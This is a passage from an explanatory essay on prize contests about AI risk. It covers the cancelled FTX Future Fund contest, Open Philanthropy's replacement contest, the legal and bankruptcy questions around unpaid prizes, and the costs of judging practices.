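| Total | $195,000 | $225,000 |

The new contest was therefore slightly better for entrants who hoped for one of the smaller prizes, unless they expected to come third. It was far worse for those who hoped to change the fund's mind, because the top prize fell from $1.5 million to $50,000. Miller had always thought the largest prize was very unlikely to be won. Before Open Philanthropy acted, he suggested that a new funder offer $250,000, $150,000 and $100,000 for the best three essays and $50,000 for each of ten more, a total of $1 million.

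Alex Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* shows how large the difference could be. The essay is still labelled an entry to the Future Fund's contest, and its headline estimate of the risk of catastrophe is about 1.6%. The fund would have paid $1.5 million for an essay that persuaded it of a figure that low, whereas Bates's essay won $25,000 from Open Philanthropy. Nobody can know whether it would have persuaded Beckstead, and the winning essays did little to persuade Open Philanthropy's judges.

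Some people who had begun work for the Future Fund's contest could not enter it in Open Philanthropy's. The Future Fund had asked about AGI by 2100 as well as by 2043, but Open Philanthropy dropped the question about 2100. The Future Fund had accepted entrants under 18 with a parent's consent, but Open Philanthropy accepted only adults. It also excluded residents of Quebec, including those in Montreal, a major centre of AI research.

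Still, the replacement contest reached many of the people it was meant for. Besides Bates and Halperin, the winners Schukraft announced included Zach Freitas-Groff, who received $37,500 for an essay that uses comparable past events to estimate the risk. A commenter who was apparently Freitas-Groff had described that project under the Future Fund's announcement on the day it appeared. Another commenter, who had been struggling to finish an essay for the old contest, wrote in December that he would submit something with or without a prize, but that the money would help him focus.

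### Other people with unpaid promises

While entrants waited for news, one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted another funder to save the AI contest because its answers would affect how the whole movement spent its money. A second reader asked why the contest mattered more than the fund's other obligations, and thought any available money should be shared openly and fairly among everyone the fund had made promises to.

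A third reader suggested paying for finished work first. Losing a grant for a project that has not begun is a real loss, but going unpaid for finished work is worse, and it will make people slower to trust the next offer. This reader was unsure how the principle applied to a prize, but argued that if the contest had led people to do extra work, cancelling it would leave that work unpaid. A new funder might honour the commitment in some way without awarding the full prizes.

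The distinction leaves out what grantees do before their projects begin. Someone who has quit a job or signed a lease because of a promised grant may be much worse off than an essayist who has lost two weeks and a small chance of $50,000. On need alone, many grantees probably had the stronger claim.

Open Philanthropy treated FTX grantees and contest entrants differently. In *Some comments on recent FTX related events*, it said it would consider grantees whose work fell within its focus areas and assess them alongside other applicants. It was also holding off on most new grants for the long-term future while it reconsidered its plans. Entrants got a public promise of a new contest eleven days after the staff resigned.

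This would be hard to defend as a fair way to compensate people for FTX's failure, but easier as a purchase. Open Philanthropy owed nothing to either group, and for $225,000, less than many single grants, it got 135 essays on questions it wanted to study.

### Which changes harm people who have already worked

Rule changes cause less trouble when no finished entry is worth less afterwards. Changes with harmless names can fail that test.

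| Change | Example | Effect on a finished entry |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Beckstead explains what counts as AGI | none, unless its author had reasonably read the rule another way |
| Wider eligibility | new ways to enter, or older work allowed | slightly lower chance of winning |
| More prizes or money | AI Alignment Prize pays $15,000 instead of $5,000 | better |
| New criteria | Open Philanthropy replaces probability thresholds with scores | better or much worse, depending on the entry |
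| Cancellation | Future Fund | no chance of winning |

One of Beckstead's clarifications came close to changing a criterion. The announcement counted AGI as developed if AI systems transformed the world as profoundly as cheap substitutes for all human labour would, and added that causing human extinction "automatically counts". On 1 November a reader asked about a narrow AI tool that helps someone create a virus that kills everybody. The published wording seemed to cover this case, but Beckstead said it would not count. He said it probably would if the AI had formed the intention itself and released the virus without human direction.

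His answer was sensible, and he admitted that he had not expressed the definition perfectly. But if an entrant had spent October adding up the ways AI could cause extinction, including by helping terrorists, part of the essay would no longer have answered the question. A sponsor in this position could promise to judge work published before a clarification under whichever reading favours the entrant.

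Widening eligibility after a contest has begun lowers each existing entrant's expected winnings. If 100 essays compete for $225,000, each is worth $2,250 on average. If a new rule lets in 35 more, the average falls to about $1,670. Few would object when the new entrants' own contest has just been cancelled. Extending the deadline also hurts some entrants, because it helps those still writing and reduces the advantage of those who worked to finish on time.

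Adding prize money is the safest change to make after work has begun. Mowshowitz and colleagues tripled the first AI Alignment Prize after receiving the entries, so the increase could not attract more competitors and only rewarded people who had already done the work.

New criteria can hurt an entrant who followed the old ones as much as cancellation would. Suppose Ines has spent seven weeks on a calculation meant to change one probability estimate, and the sponsor then decides to reward clear definitions. Her essay is still in the contest, but she would have written a different one under the new criteria. Open Philanthropy avoided this complaint by calling its contest new and announcing its criteria nearly three months before the deadline, which gave people time to revise.

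### When a prize offer is a contract

In a prize contest, the sponsor promises money in return for an act, and the entrant accepts by doing it. Lawyers call this a unilateral contract, whereas most contracts exchange one promise for another. In the 1890s an English court made the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company pay a customer the £100 it had offered in an advertisement to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. The company said the offer was only advertising, but it had also announced that it had put £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity, and the judges took that as a sign that the offer was serious.

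A sponsor can usually withdraw such an offer before anyone acts on it. Many American courts don't let it withdraw the offer from someone who has begun the requested act, although that person must still finish to be paid. Preparation generally doesn't count as beginning. Arel, who had done research but had no entry, would have had a weaker case than someone who published in October. He might have argued instead that the fund should have expected people to rely on its promise. A court that accepts this argument may award only the value of the wasted effort.

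An essay could earn one of the largest prizes only by changing the fund's probabilities, and the fund kept final discretion over whether it had. No entrant could therefore have shown that they were owed $500,000. The guaranteed minimum was a firmer promise, because the fund said that it would reward the most informative entries even if none changed its mind. The fund had also said that it might change or discontinue the prizes after 23 December, which suggests that it had given up the right to do so earlier.

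But entrants had also agreed that FTX Philanthropy and its affiliates would not be liable for damages of any type arising from the contest or the prizes. A court might refuse to apply that term to the promise to pay, because the sponsor would then be free to ignore its promise. Still, making that argument would be difficult and expensive for an entrant seeking a modest sum. If 100 entrants had shared the guaranteed $195,000 equally, each would have received $1,950.

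Open Philanthropy went further in its 2023 rules, under which each entrant acknowledged that entering created no "relationship or contract" with the sponsor. Read literally, this seems to conflict with the rest of the rules, in which entrants agreed to private arbitration, gave up various claims and granted a permanent licence to use their essays. It is hard to see what would bind them to those terms without a contract. A court might read the sentence more narrowly, as denying only that entrants had become employees or agents. When David Frankel sued over the robocall contest, the courts treated the contest rules as terms he had accepted.

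### The right to stop a contest

Open Philanthropy could modify, suspend or end its contest "at any time for any reason", including financial difficulties, without telling entrants individually. An entrant who read only these terms might conclude that the $225,000 in prize money was not guaranteed.

Later in the same clause, however, Open Philanthropy promised that if it ended the contest before choosing winners, it would post a notice and "make alternate arrangements to award the prizes". This is much better for entrants than an ordinary cancellation clause, because Open Philanthropy was still supposed to give away the money even if it stopped the judging. If its judges had all resigned in July, for example, it could have asked outside researchers to pick six essays from those already received.

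Open Philanthropy did not say what the promised arrangements would be or when it would make them, so a lottery among the entrants might have satisfied the wording. It also kept the right to change any rule by posting the change online, so it could in theory have deleted the promise and then cancelled the contest. A court might have stopped it from doing that to people who had already entered, but a sponsor can avoid the question by exempting this promise from its right to change the rules.

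The clause also bound only Open Philanthropy. The rules named the related Good Ventures Foundation as a possible source of the prize money and said that whoever provided the money had no obligation to entrants. This normally makes no difference, but if the sponsor ran out of money, entrants would have a claim only against the sponsor, even if the funder could still pay.

### What an unpaid entrant could claim in a bankruptcy

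An entrant would first have to find out who owed the money. The Future Fund's terms mention FTX Foundation, FTX Philanthropy and a "Sponsor" without explaining how they were related. A claim against a charity with no assets is not worth filing, even if a related company is selling billions of dollars' worth of property.

If the right company is bankrupt, the entrant files a claim by a date that the court sets. Lenders with security over particular assets come first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and by debts that the law favours, such as some wages and taxes. An unpaid prize is normally an ordinary debt. Ordinary creditors share whatever is left in proportion to what they are owed, so an entrant with a claim of *C* receives

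*C* × *A* / *D*

where *A* is the money left for ordinary creditors and *D* is the total that they are owed.

Suppose a bankrupt sponsor has $10 million left for ordinary creditors who are owed $40 million. If the judges had already awarded Ines $25,000, she would receive $6,250. If nobody had judged her essay, the court would have to value her chance of winning. If that chance were one in twenty, her claim would be worth $1,250 and she would receive about $310, which might not pay for an hour of a lawyer's time.

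Even a winner who has been paid may have to return the money. A bankruptcy court can reverse some payments that a failing company made before it collapsed, so that the recipients do not gain at the expense of everyone else. In the United States, the court can usually go back two years to reverse payments that brought the company too little in return. The Future Fund opened in February 2022, nine months before the bankruptcy, so all its payments were recent enough to be at risk if they came from a bankrupt company.

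After FTX collapsed, some people asked for money they had been promised, while others tried to return grants before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* also found people at funded organisations who feared they would have to repay. A prize winner would have had a better defence than most grantees because the winner had already delivered the essay. But the bankrupt company's lawyers could have replied that an essay on AI risk was worth very little to a cryptocurrency exchange.

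### Other contests that did not pay

The same collapse ended another alignment contest. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, offered prizes of $50,000 to $100,000 in *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* for ideas on measuring the safety of AI systems. It promised to award at least $100,000 and up to $500,000 in total, and planned to accept entries until August 2023. The money came from a Future Fund programme that let other people choose where to give it.

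Entrants learned of the cancellation almost by accident, when one asked on the forum whether the contest was still open because its website was down. Someone replied that it was cancelled, and a colleague confirmed that FTX's collapse had ended the funding. The entrant suggested marking the contest as closed on every forum that advertised it. That would have taken a few minutes, and until somebody did it, a researcher could have spent weeks on an entry for a cancelled prize.

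The center announced a similar contest in March 2024, with $250,000 from another funder, Schmidt Sciences. According to the center's *USD250k in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement*, benchmarks released before the new contest opened could not win. This rule is normal for a sponsor that wants new work, but it excluded any benchmark that a researcher had built for the first contest and released when the money disappeared. Open Philanthropy had backdated its eligibility to prevent this.

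A later contest outside AI was worse in one respect, because the winners had already been chosen. In March 2023 SciFidea, a science fiction publisher, opened a story contest with ten prizes of $20,000 and ten of $2,000, a total of $220,000, which is almost the same as Open Philanthropy's pool. File 770's *SciFidea Dyson Sphere Contest Results Announced But Prizes Not Being Paid* reported that SciFidea named the winners and then said it did not have the money. The winners would at least have found it easy to show what they were owed.

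### Securing the prize money

Under the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions*, a federal agency may not announce a contest until Congress has appropriated all the advertised prize money, or a private donor or a state or local government has committed it in writing. An agency that wants to increase a prize must find the extra money first. A similar U.S. Code provision for NASA also bars the agency from moving prize money to other uses until ten fiscal years have passed.

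The rule does not apply to private sponsors, and it might not have protected the Future Fund's entrants even if it had. A written commitment from a private donor satisfies the rule, and before November 2022 most people would have accepted one from FTX. The rule prevents a sponsor from advertising money it has not yet raised, but it does not protect entrants when a donor promises money and then cannot pay.

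Entrants are safer if the sponsor has already transferred the prize money to an independent charity or law firm, with written instructions to pay the winners. A separate account in the sponsor's own name would give them little protection, because the sponsor's creditors could probably still reach it. Even a transfer to a third party might be reversed if the sponsor was already insolvent at the time, so the best time to make one is before the contest opens, which also leaves the most time for any problem to come to light.

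This is harder for a sponsor that offers large prizes it does not expect to award. If someone had persuaded the Future Fund to make the largest possible change to all three of its probabilities, it would have owed $3.5 million, about 18 times its guaranteed minimum of $195,000. A sponsor in that position could set aside the guaranteed minimum and tell entrants that the larger prizes depend on its finances. Some US states require a bond for certain prize promotions, according to Globig's *Prize Promotion*. With a bond, an insurer promises to pay if the sponsor can't.

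Entrants also need someone to choose the winners. The Future Fund's prizes depended largely on whether essays changed the minds of Beckstead and his colleagues, who had all resigned, so money alone would not have been enough to complete the judging. Beckstead could have promised to finish the judging as a private person, or the fund could have named substitutes, such as the forecasters it had planned to hire for its second panel.

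A backup funder can supply both money and judges, as Open Philanthropy did without having promised to. But entrants still had to wait until March to find out what the prizes were. A funder that agreed in advance could settle the amounts and eligible dates before they were needed. Its money should come from a different source than the original funder's. The Center for AI Safety would have been a poor backup for the Future Fund, since the same bankruptcy stopped both organizations' contests.

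A date after which the rules can't change protects entrants from a sponsor that has the money but changes its mind. The Future Fund's date came two weeks into the contest, early enough to be useful. Open Philanthropy had no such date. A sponsor could set such a date and still allow itself to add prizes or fix mistakes in an entrant's favour.

Finally, a sponsor can promise to pay something for finished work if it cancels the contest. Open Philanthropy offered $200 for every good-faith entry in its Cause Exploration Prizes. Paying 100 entrants that amount after a cancellation would cost $20,000, which is small enough to set aside at the start. A $200 payment would not have made up for porby's week of work or Arel's fortnight. But each entrant would have received something without having to prove what their chance of winning was worth, and the sponsor would have had to contact them all to pay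 it.

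## What these practices cost a small funder

Sponsors pay for most of these practices with the time of their judges and staff. For each round of judging, multiply the number of entries by the judges who read each one and by the hours per reading. Then add up the rounds and include the hours for feedback, appeals and administration:

hours = sum over rounds of (entries × judges per entry × hours per reading) + feedback + appeals + administration

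Open Philanthropy's 2023 rules set a range for the number of judges in each round and a minimum of 24 finalists. Schukraft reported 135 entries.

Everything else here is an assumption: a reading takes 10 minutes in the first round, 40 in the second and 90 in the third, every entry passes the first round, exactly 24 reach the third, and a judge's time costs $100 an hour.

| Round | Entries | Judges per entry | Minutes per reading (assumed) | Fewest hours | Most hours |
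|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 1–2 | 10 | 22.5 | 45 |
| 2 | 135 | 1–4 | 40 | 90 | 360 |
| 3 | 24 | 1–8 | 90 | 36 | 288 |
| Total | | | | 148.5 | 693 |
| Cost at $100 an hour | | | | $14,850 | $69,300 |
| Share of the $225,000 pool | | | | 7% | 31% |

Judging under the same rules could therefore cost 7% of the prize money or 31%. An extra judge for every finalist adds 36 hours, but an extra judge in the second round adds 90, because second-round judges also read the essays that don't reach the final.

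The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If second-round readings took 80 minutes, the range would be about 239 to 1,053 hours. At $300 an hour, which may be closer to the value of a senior researcher's time, the most thorough version would cost almost as much as the prizes.

### Why small prizes carry a heavier burden

Suppose the judges also spend 20 minutes writing to each of the 129 losing entrants. That takes 43 hours and costs $4,300, or about 2% of the pool. The first round of the AI Alignment Prize had about 40 entries, six winners and $15,000 in prizes. The same feedback for its 34 losing entries would take about 11 hours and cost $1,130, nearly 8% of the pool. If the organisers had kept to the $5,000 pool they originally planned, the feedback would have cost 23% of it.

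Judging costs a small funder more relative to its prize money because the work depends on the number of entries, which doesn't fall in proportion to the prize pool. Open Philanthropy offered 15 times as much as the AI Alignment Prize paid in that round but received only about 3.4 times as many entries, so it had $1,667 of prize money per entry, compared with $375 for the AI Alignment Prize. The cheapest version of Open Philanthropy's judging works out at $110 per entry, which would have been equivalent to 29% of the AI Alignment Prize's pool. The most thorough version, at $513 per entry, would have cost more than the whole pool.

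A small sponsor also can't predict how many people will enter. *AI alignment prize winners and next round* describes the entries as "much more than we dared to hope for". The organisers were pleased, but the extra entries also meant more reading.

Some tasks, such as writing the rules or arranging payment, take as long for a small contest as for a large one. In *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten describes giving away $1.5 million in small grants. PayPal's fee on $50,000 would have been over $1,000, and banks capped transfers or rejected account details. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, eventually took over most of the payments. According to *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025), Manifund handled the administration of a later round.

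### Organisers' accounts of their workload

LessWrong's reference page on the AI Alignment Prize lists two bottlenecks, the organisers' time and a lack of prestige. The organisers did not publish how many hours they spent on it. Slepnev said he suggested ending the prize mainly because a project without growth was no fun to work on.

A rough calculation fits his account. If three people each spent an hour on every entry, the first round would have taken about 120 hours and the fourth only 30, spread over more than five months. By this measure, the organisers were keenest to continue when they had the most reading to do. But they also spent time on feedback and publicity, and 30 hours is a lot for someone with another job.

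A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that each entry to Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prizes took about 1.4 hours to judge, with a plausible range of half an hour to four hours. The formula gives 1.1 to 5.1 hours per entry for the 2023 contest. Both figures are guesses, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

Grant reviewers report spending longer on each reading. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed people who had applied to two British research councils or assessed applications for them. Reviewers spent a median of five hours on each application. Only 13% of the reviewers answered the survey, and grant applications contain budgets and methods that essays don't. But if each final-round reading took five hours, that round alone would take 120 to 960 hours.

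Part-time assessors can fall behind even with much shorter readings. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on AI safety and other long-term risks, received 878 applications in the year to March 2023. Its outgoing chair wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that managers generally worked three to ten hours a week. Five managers, the number when she joined, working those hours for 48 weeks would have had 0.8 to 2.7 hours per application. The median applicant waited 29 days for a decision, but the average wait was 54 days because some applicants waited a very long time.

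She thought accepting applications all year had made this worse, since part-time managers had to track many separate deadlines. Nadia Asparouhova, who ran a programme of small grants called Helium, also accepted applications at any time but reviewed them only in the last week of each quarter. A contest with one deadline also groups the reviewing together, which makes it easier to book judges in advance.

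A small funder can also borrow experts. The Astral Codex Ten blogger had 656 applications and advice to answer them within a month or two. At 40 minutes each, one reader would have needed about 11 working weeks. He got help from specialists at effective altruist organisations and recruited five acquaintances for the biology proposals. These five people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.55, but his own guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. The help probably improved his decisions as well as saving him time, though the experts spent hours that he did not pay for.

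Volunteers can also run out of time. The *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* named five judges in advance. One withdrew because of timing, and another apologised for commenting on only some of the winners. The organisers made the first reading easier by asking every entrant for a summary of 100 to 200 words.

### Entrants' hours

Entrants spend far more time on a contest than its judges do. The commenter who estimated judging time for the Cause Exploration Prizes guessed that an average entry took 27 hours to research and write, with a range of 15 to 50. At those rates, the 129 losing entries in the 2023 contest took about 3,500 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, with a range of about 1,900 to 6,500 hours.

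Entrants would have spent some of that time on the same work without the contest. Two people spent about 220 hours on an entry to the Cause Exploration Prizes and won an honourable mention and $500, or about $2.30 an hour. They were already working on the subject and reused much of the writing, and one of them estimated that skipping the contest would have saved only about 44 hours.

*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for whether a competition costs more than it gives away, which compares the total cost of applying, assessing and administering with the money awarded. In one private call for computer science research, 1,090 applicants competed for $120,000 and two won. If each application had cost $110, the cost of applying would have about equalled the money awarded.

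If each essay in Open Philanthropy's contest took 27 hours, the entrants' time alone would have been worth as much as the prizes at about $62 an hour. The equivalent figure for the first round of the AI Alignment Prize is about $14 an hour, so entrants' time in that smaller contest may well have been worth more than the prize money.

But the test assigns no value to the work itself. That is nearly right for a rejected grant application, which few people besides its assessors will read. A prize sponsor, however, wants the essays themselves, and readers can use even those that didn't win.

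The best measurements of applicants' time still come from research grants. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) surveyed medical researchers who had applied to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in 2012. A proposal took an average of 34 working days, so all 3,727 proposals took about 550 working years. That time was worth A$66 million in salaries, or 14% of the council's funding budget. Only 21% of the proposals that reached review won a grant.

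Australian researchers who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to succeed. Those who submitted several could not predict which would win, so they could not have saved time by sending only their best. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) likewise found no link between hours and success among American astronomers and psychologists, whose proposals took an average of 171 hours. These figures don't transfer directly to essays, since the Australian proposals were 80 to 120 pages long.

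Pollitt and colleagues estimated that the whole grant process cost 13% of the money awarded and that applicants bore 89% of this cost. If an entry to the 2023 essay contest took 27 hours and an entrant's time was worth $50 an hour, entrants would have borne a similar share, between 72% and 92%. But the total cost would have been between 88% and 112% of the prize money, mainly because only 4% of the essays succeeded, compared with about 23% of the grant applicants.

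### When an hour of judging saves more than it costs

Sponsors pay for judging but not for entrants' wasted work, so they have little financial reason to prevent that waste. Judging after the deadline can improve the choice of winners, but it saves entrants' time only if it changes what they do next.

An hour spent before people write their entries can save much more. If a sponsor spends *H* hours on something that saves each of *N* entrants *s* hours, it saves more time than it uses when

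*N* × *s* > *H*

Suppose Open Philanthropy had spent four hours explaining which arguments its judges already knew. If that had saved each of the 135 entrants half an hour, it would have saved them about 68 hours in total.

A short first stage, like the one AI Alignment Awards used, can do better still. If judges spend ten minutes on each of 135 outlines and turn away 95 people who would each have spent another 20 hours on a full essay, they save 84 hours of entrants' time for every hour of reading. They also avoid reading those essays. The saving is smaller if some of those entrants would have written the essay anyway, and judges may reject a good idea because its outline was poor.

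The time applicants save with a two-stage process depends partly on how many of them the first stage turns away and how much of their work the rest can reuse. Herbert and colleagues considered a preliminary application that takes a quarter of the usual time and eliminates 30% of applicants. Total application time falls by 22.5% if successful applicants can reuse all of that work in the full proposal, but by only 5% if they can't reuse any of it.

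Some evidence suggests that a small funder can run a short process. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* reports on four rounds at an Australian health research centre, each worth around A$300,000. Applicants spent an average of about seven days on their applications, received written feedback and had a decision within eight weeks. The study had no comparison group, but seven days is much less than 34 days.

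Simplifying the form may not be enough to reduce applicants' work. According to Medical Xpress' *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015), Herbert's co-author Adrian Barnett and colleagues found that applicants to the medical research council spent 614 working years on proposals in 2014, up from 574 in 2012, even though the council had removed fields from its online form. Applicants can use the time they save to polish the rest of the proposal. Limiting the length of the argument is probably more effective.

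Feedback after the decision can also save time by preventing a second failed entry. Twenty minutes of a judge's time costs $33. If an entrant's time is worth $50 an hour, not writing another 27-hour essay saves $1,350. The feedback therefore saves as much as it costs if it stops about one recipient in 40 from writing another essay that would fail, provided it doesn't discourage people whose next essay would have been good.

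### Ranking the practices by cost

The table gives approximate hours for a contest with 135 entries and one with 40, each with six winners. The times for setting dates, sending emails, writing comments on winners and moving the prize money are assumptions. The appeals figures are based on an assumed rate of one appeal for every ten losing entries.

| Practice | Hours for 135 entries | Hours for 40 entries | Complaint it answers |
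|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a decision date and a last date for rule changes | 1 | 1 | slow decisions, changed rules |
| Send automatic receipts and email every result | 2 | 2 | silence, doubts about whether an entry arrived |
| Send stock reasons to losing entrants | 6 | 5 | unexplained rejections |
| Publish comments on each winner | 6 | 6 | unexplained choice of winners |
| Hear appeals on procedure | 8 | 2 | lost or mishandled entries |
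| Place the prize money with an independent holder | 10, plus fees | 10, plus fees | cancelled contests |
| Hear appeals on merit | 26 | 7 | a result the entrant thinks wrong |
| Write 20 minutes of comments per losing entry | 43 | 11 | unexplained rejections |
| Add a second reader for every entry in the main round | 90 | 27 | entries rejected after a glance |

The first six practices together take about 33 hours in the larger contest and 26 in the smaller one. At $100 an hour, that time costs 1.5% of Open Philanthropy's prize pool but 17% of a $15,000 pool. The practices address most of what entrants complain about, but not doubts about whether anyone read an entry carefully, which cost more to settle.

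Stock reasons take little time because judges write them only once. TripleByte, a company that assessed software engineers for employers, built much of its feedback from prewritten passages. Someone who had interviewed candidates there estimated that choosing the right passages took 30 seconds per person. The table also includes five hours for writing the passages, and a sponsor could reuse them in its next contest.

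The Future Fund declined to give detailed feedback to more than 1,600 unsuccessful grant applicants. One of its staff said that giving feedback would significantly reduce the team's output for the year, and worried that angry applicants might post badly worded comments online or threaten to sue. At 20 minutes per applicant, writing comments would have taken about 533 hours, compared with 13 hours for ticking boxes. In response to the fund, the interviewer said these fears were greatly exaggerated, since TripleByte had given feedback to every candidate without such trouble.

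### What contests of three sizes could promise

A $10,000 contest might attract 30 entries. With a limit of 2,000 words, one person could read each in 15 minutes and a second could read the best ten, taking ten hours in total. Another ten hours would cover dates, receipts, stock reasons for decisions, procedural questions and comments on three winners. At $100 an hour, this would cost $2,000, or 20% of the pool. The sponsor could promise a full reading of every entry, but not individual comments or appeals on merit. It could also ask a charity that already handles such payments to hold the money. If even 20 hours is too much, the sponsor could reward published work without a call for entries, as Harms did.

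A sponsor with a $200,000 prize pool and 120 entries could afford to promise each entrant two full readings and written comments. Using one screener, two judges in the second round and four judges for each of 24 finalists would take 324 hours at the reading times assumed for Open Philanthropy. Comments for the 114 losing entrants would add 38 hours, and the six practices that take the least time would add about 33. These 395 hours would cost $39,500, again about 20% of the pool. The sponsor could spend less by sending comments only to entrants who ask for them.

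A $1 million contest could also pay for an independent check. Suppose it received 300 entries and had two screeners, three judges for every entry in the second round and eight for each of 40 finalists. Judging would take 1,180 hours. If three outside readers each spent 90 minutes on every one of the 40 best essays that missed the final, the check would take another 180 hours. Written comments for 290 losing entrants and 50 hours for the cheaper practices would bring the total to about 1,500 hours, at a cost equal to 15% of the pool. A sponsor with this much money also has little excuse for failing to protect it from creditors.

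### Spending the money on prizes or grants instead

Every dollar spent on process could have gone to a winner or a grantee. The most thorough judging that Open Philanthropy's rules allowed would cost $54,450 more than the cheapest, a difference larger than one of its first prizes. The Astral Codex Ten blogger cited an estimate that a good global health charity saves a life for about $5,000, so that difference might save about 11 lives. He told people who expected to evaluate grants carelessly to give to existing charities instead.

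The chair of the Long-Term Future Fund stopped requiring detailed public reports on grants because the growing number of applications had overwhelmed the fund's managers. She thought it was right to give up some public knowledge to make more good grants, though she accepted that others could disagree. For similar reasons, the fund now gives feedback only when a manager particularly wants to.

Her argument is strong for a fund with more good applications than it has time to assess, because an hour saved on reports can go towards another grant. It is weaker for a contest with six prizes, because saving an hour on explanations doesn't add another prize. The sponsor could put the money it saves into larger prizes, but it is unclear how much they would achieve. Slepnev guessed that offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries, while another participant in the same discussion thought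 nobody had yet made a serious enough attempt at offering more money.

Some people value the judging more than the prizes. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave prizes for the best posts on the Effective Altruism Forum for three years, with judges who worked many hours unpaid. It stopped in 2021 because the prizes did not seem to be a strong incentive for most authors. Several readers replied that they would miss the prize because it helped them find good posts, and one wanted the selection to continue with or without money. Readers who cared enough to comment may not be typical, but they valued the judges' choices and explanations, which a sponsor would cut first if it wanted to spend more on prizes.

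The objection is most convincing for expensive practices in small contests. In a $15,000 contest with 40 entries, a second reader and written comments for every losing entrant would take 38 hours and cost about $3,800, a quarter of the pool. If the readers are alignment researchers, they might do more good by spending that time on research. But publishing two dates, setting up automatic receipts and emailing every result takes only three hours, in which a researcher wouldn't get much done.
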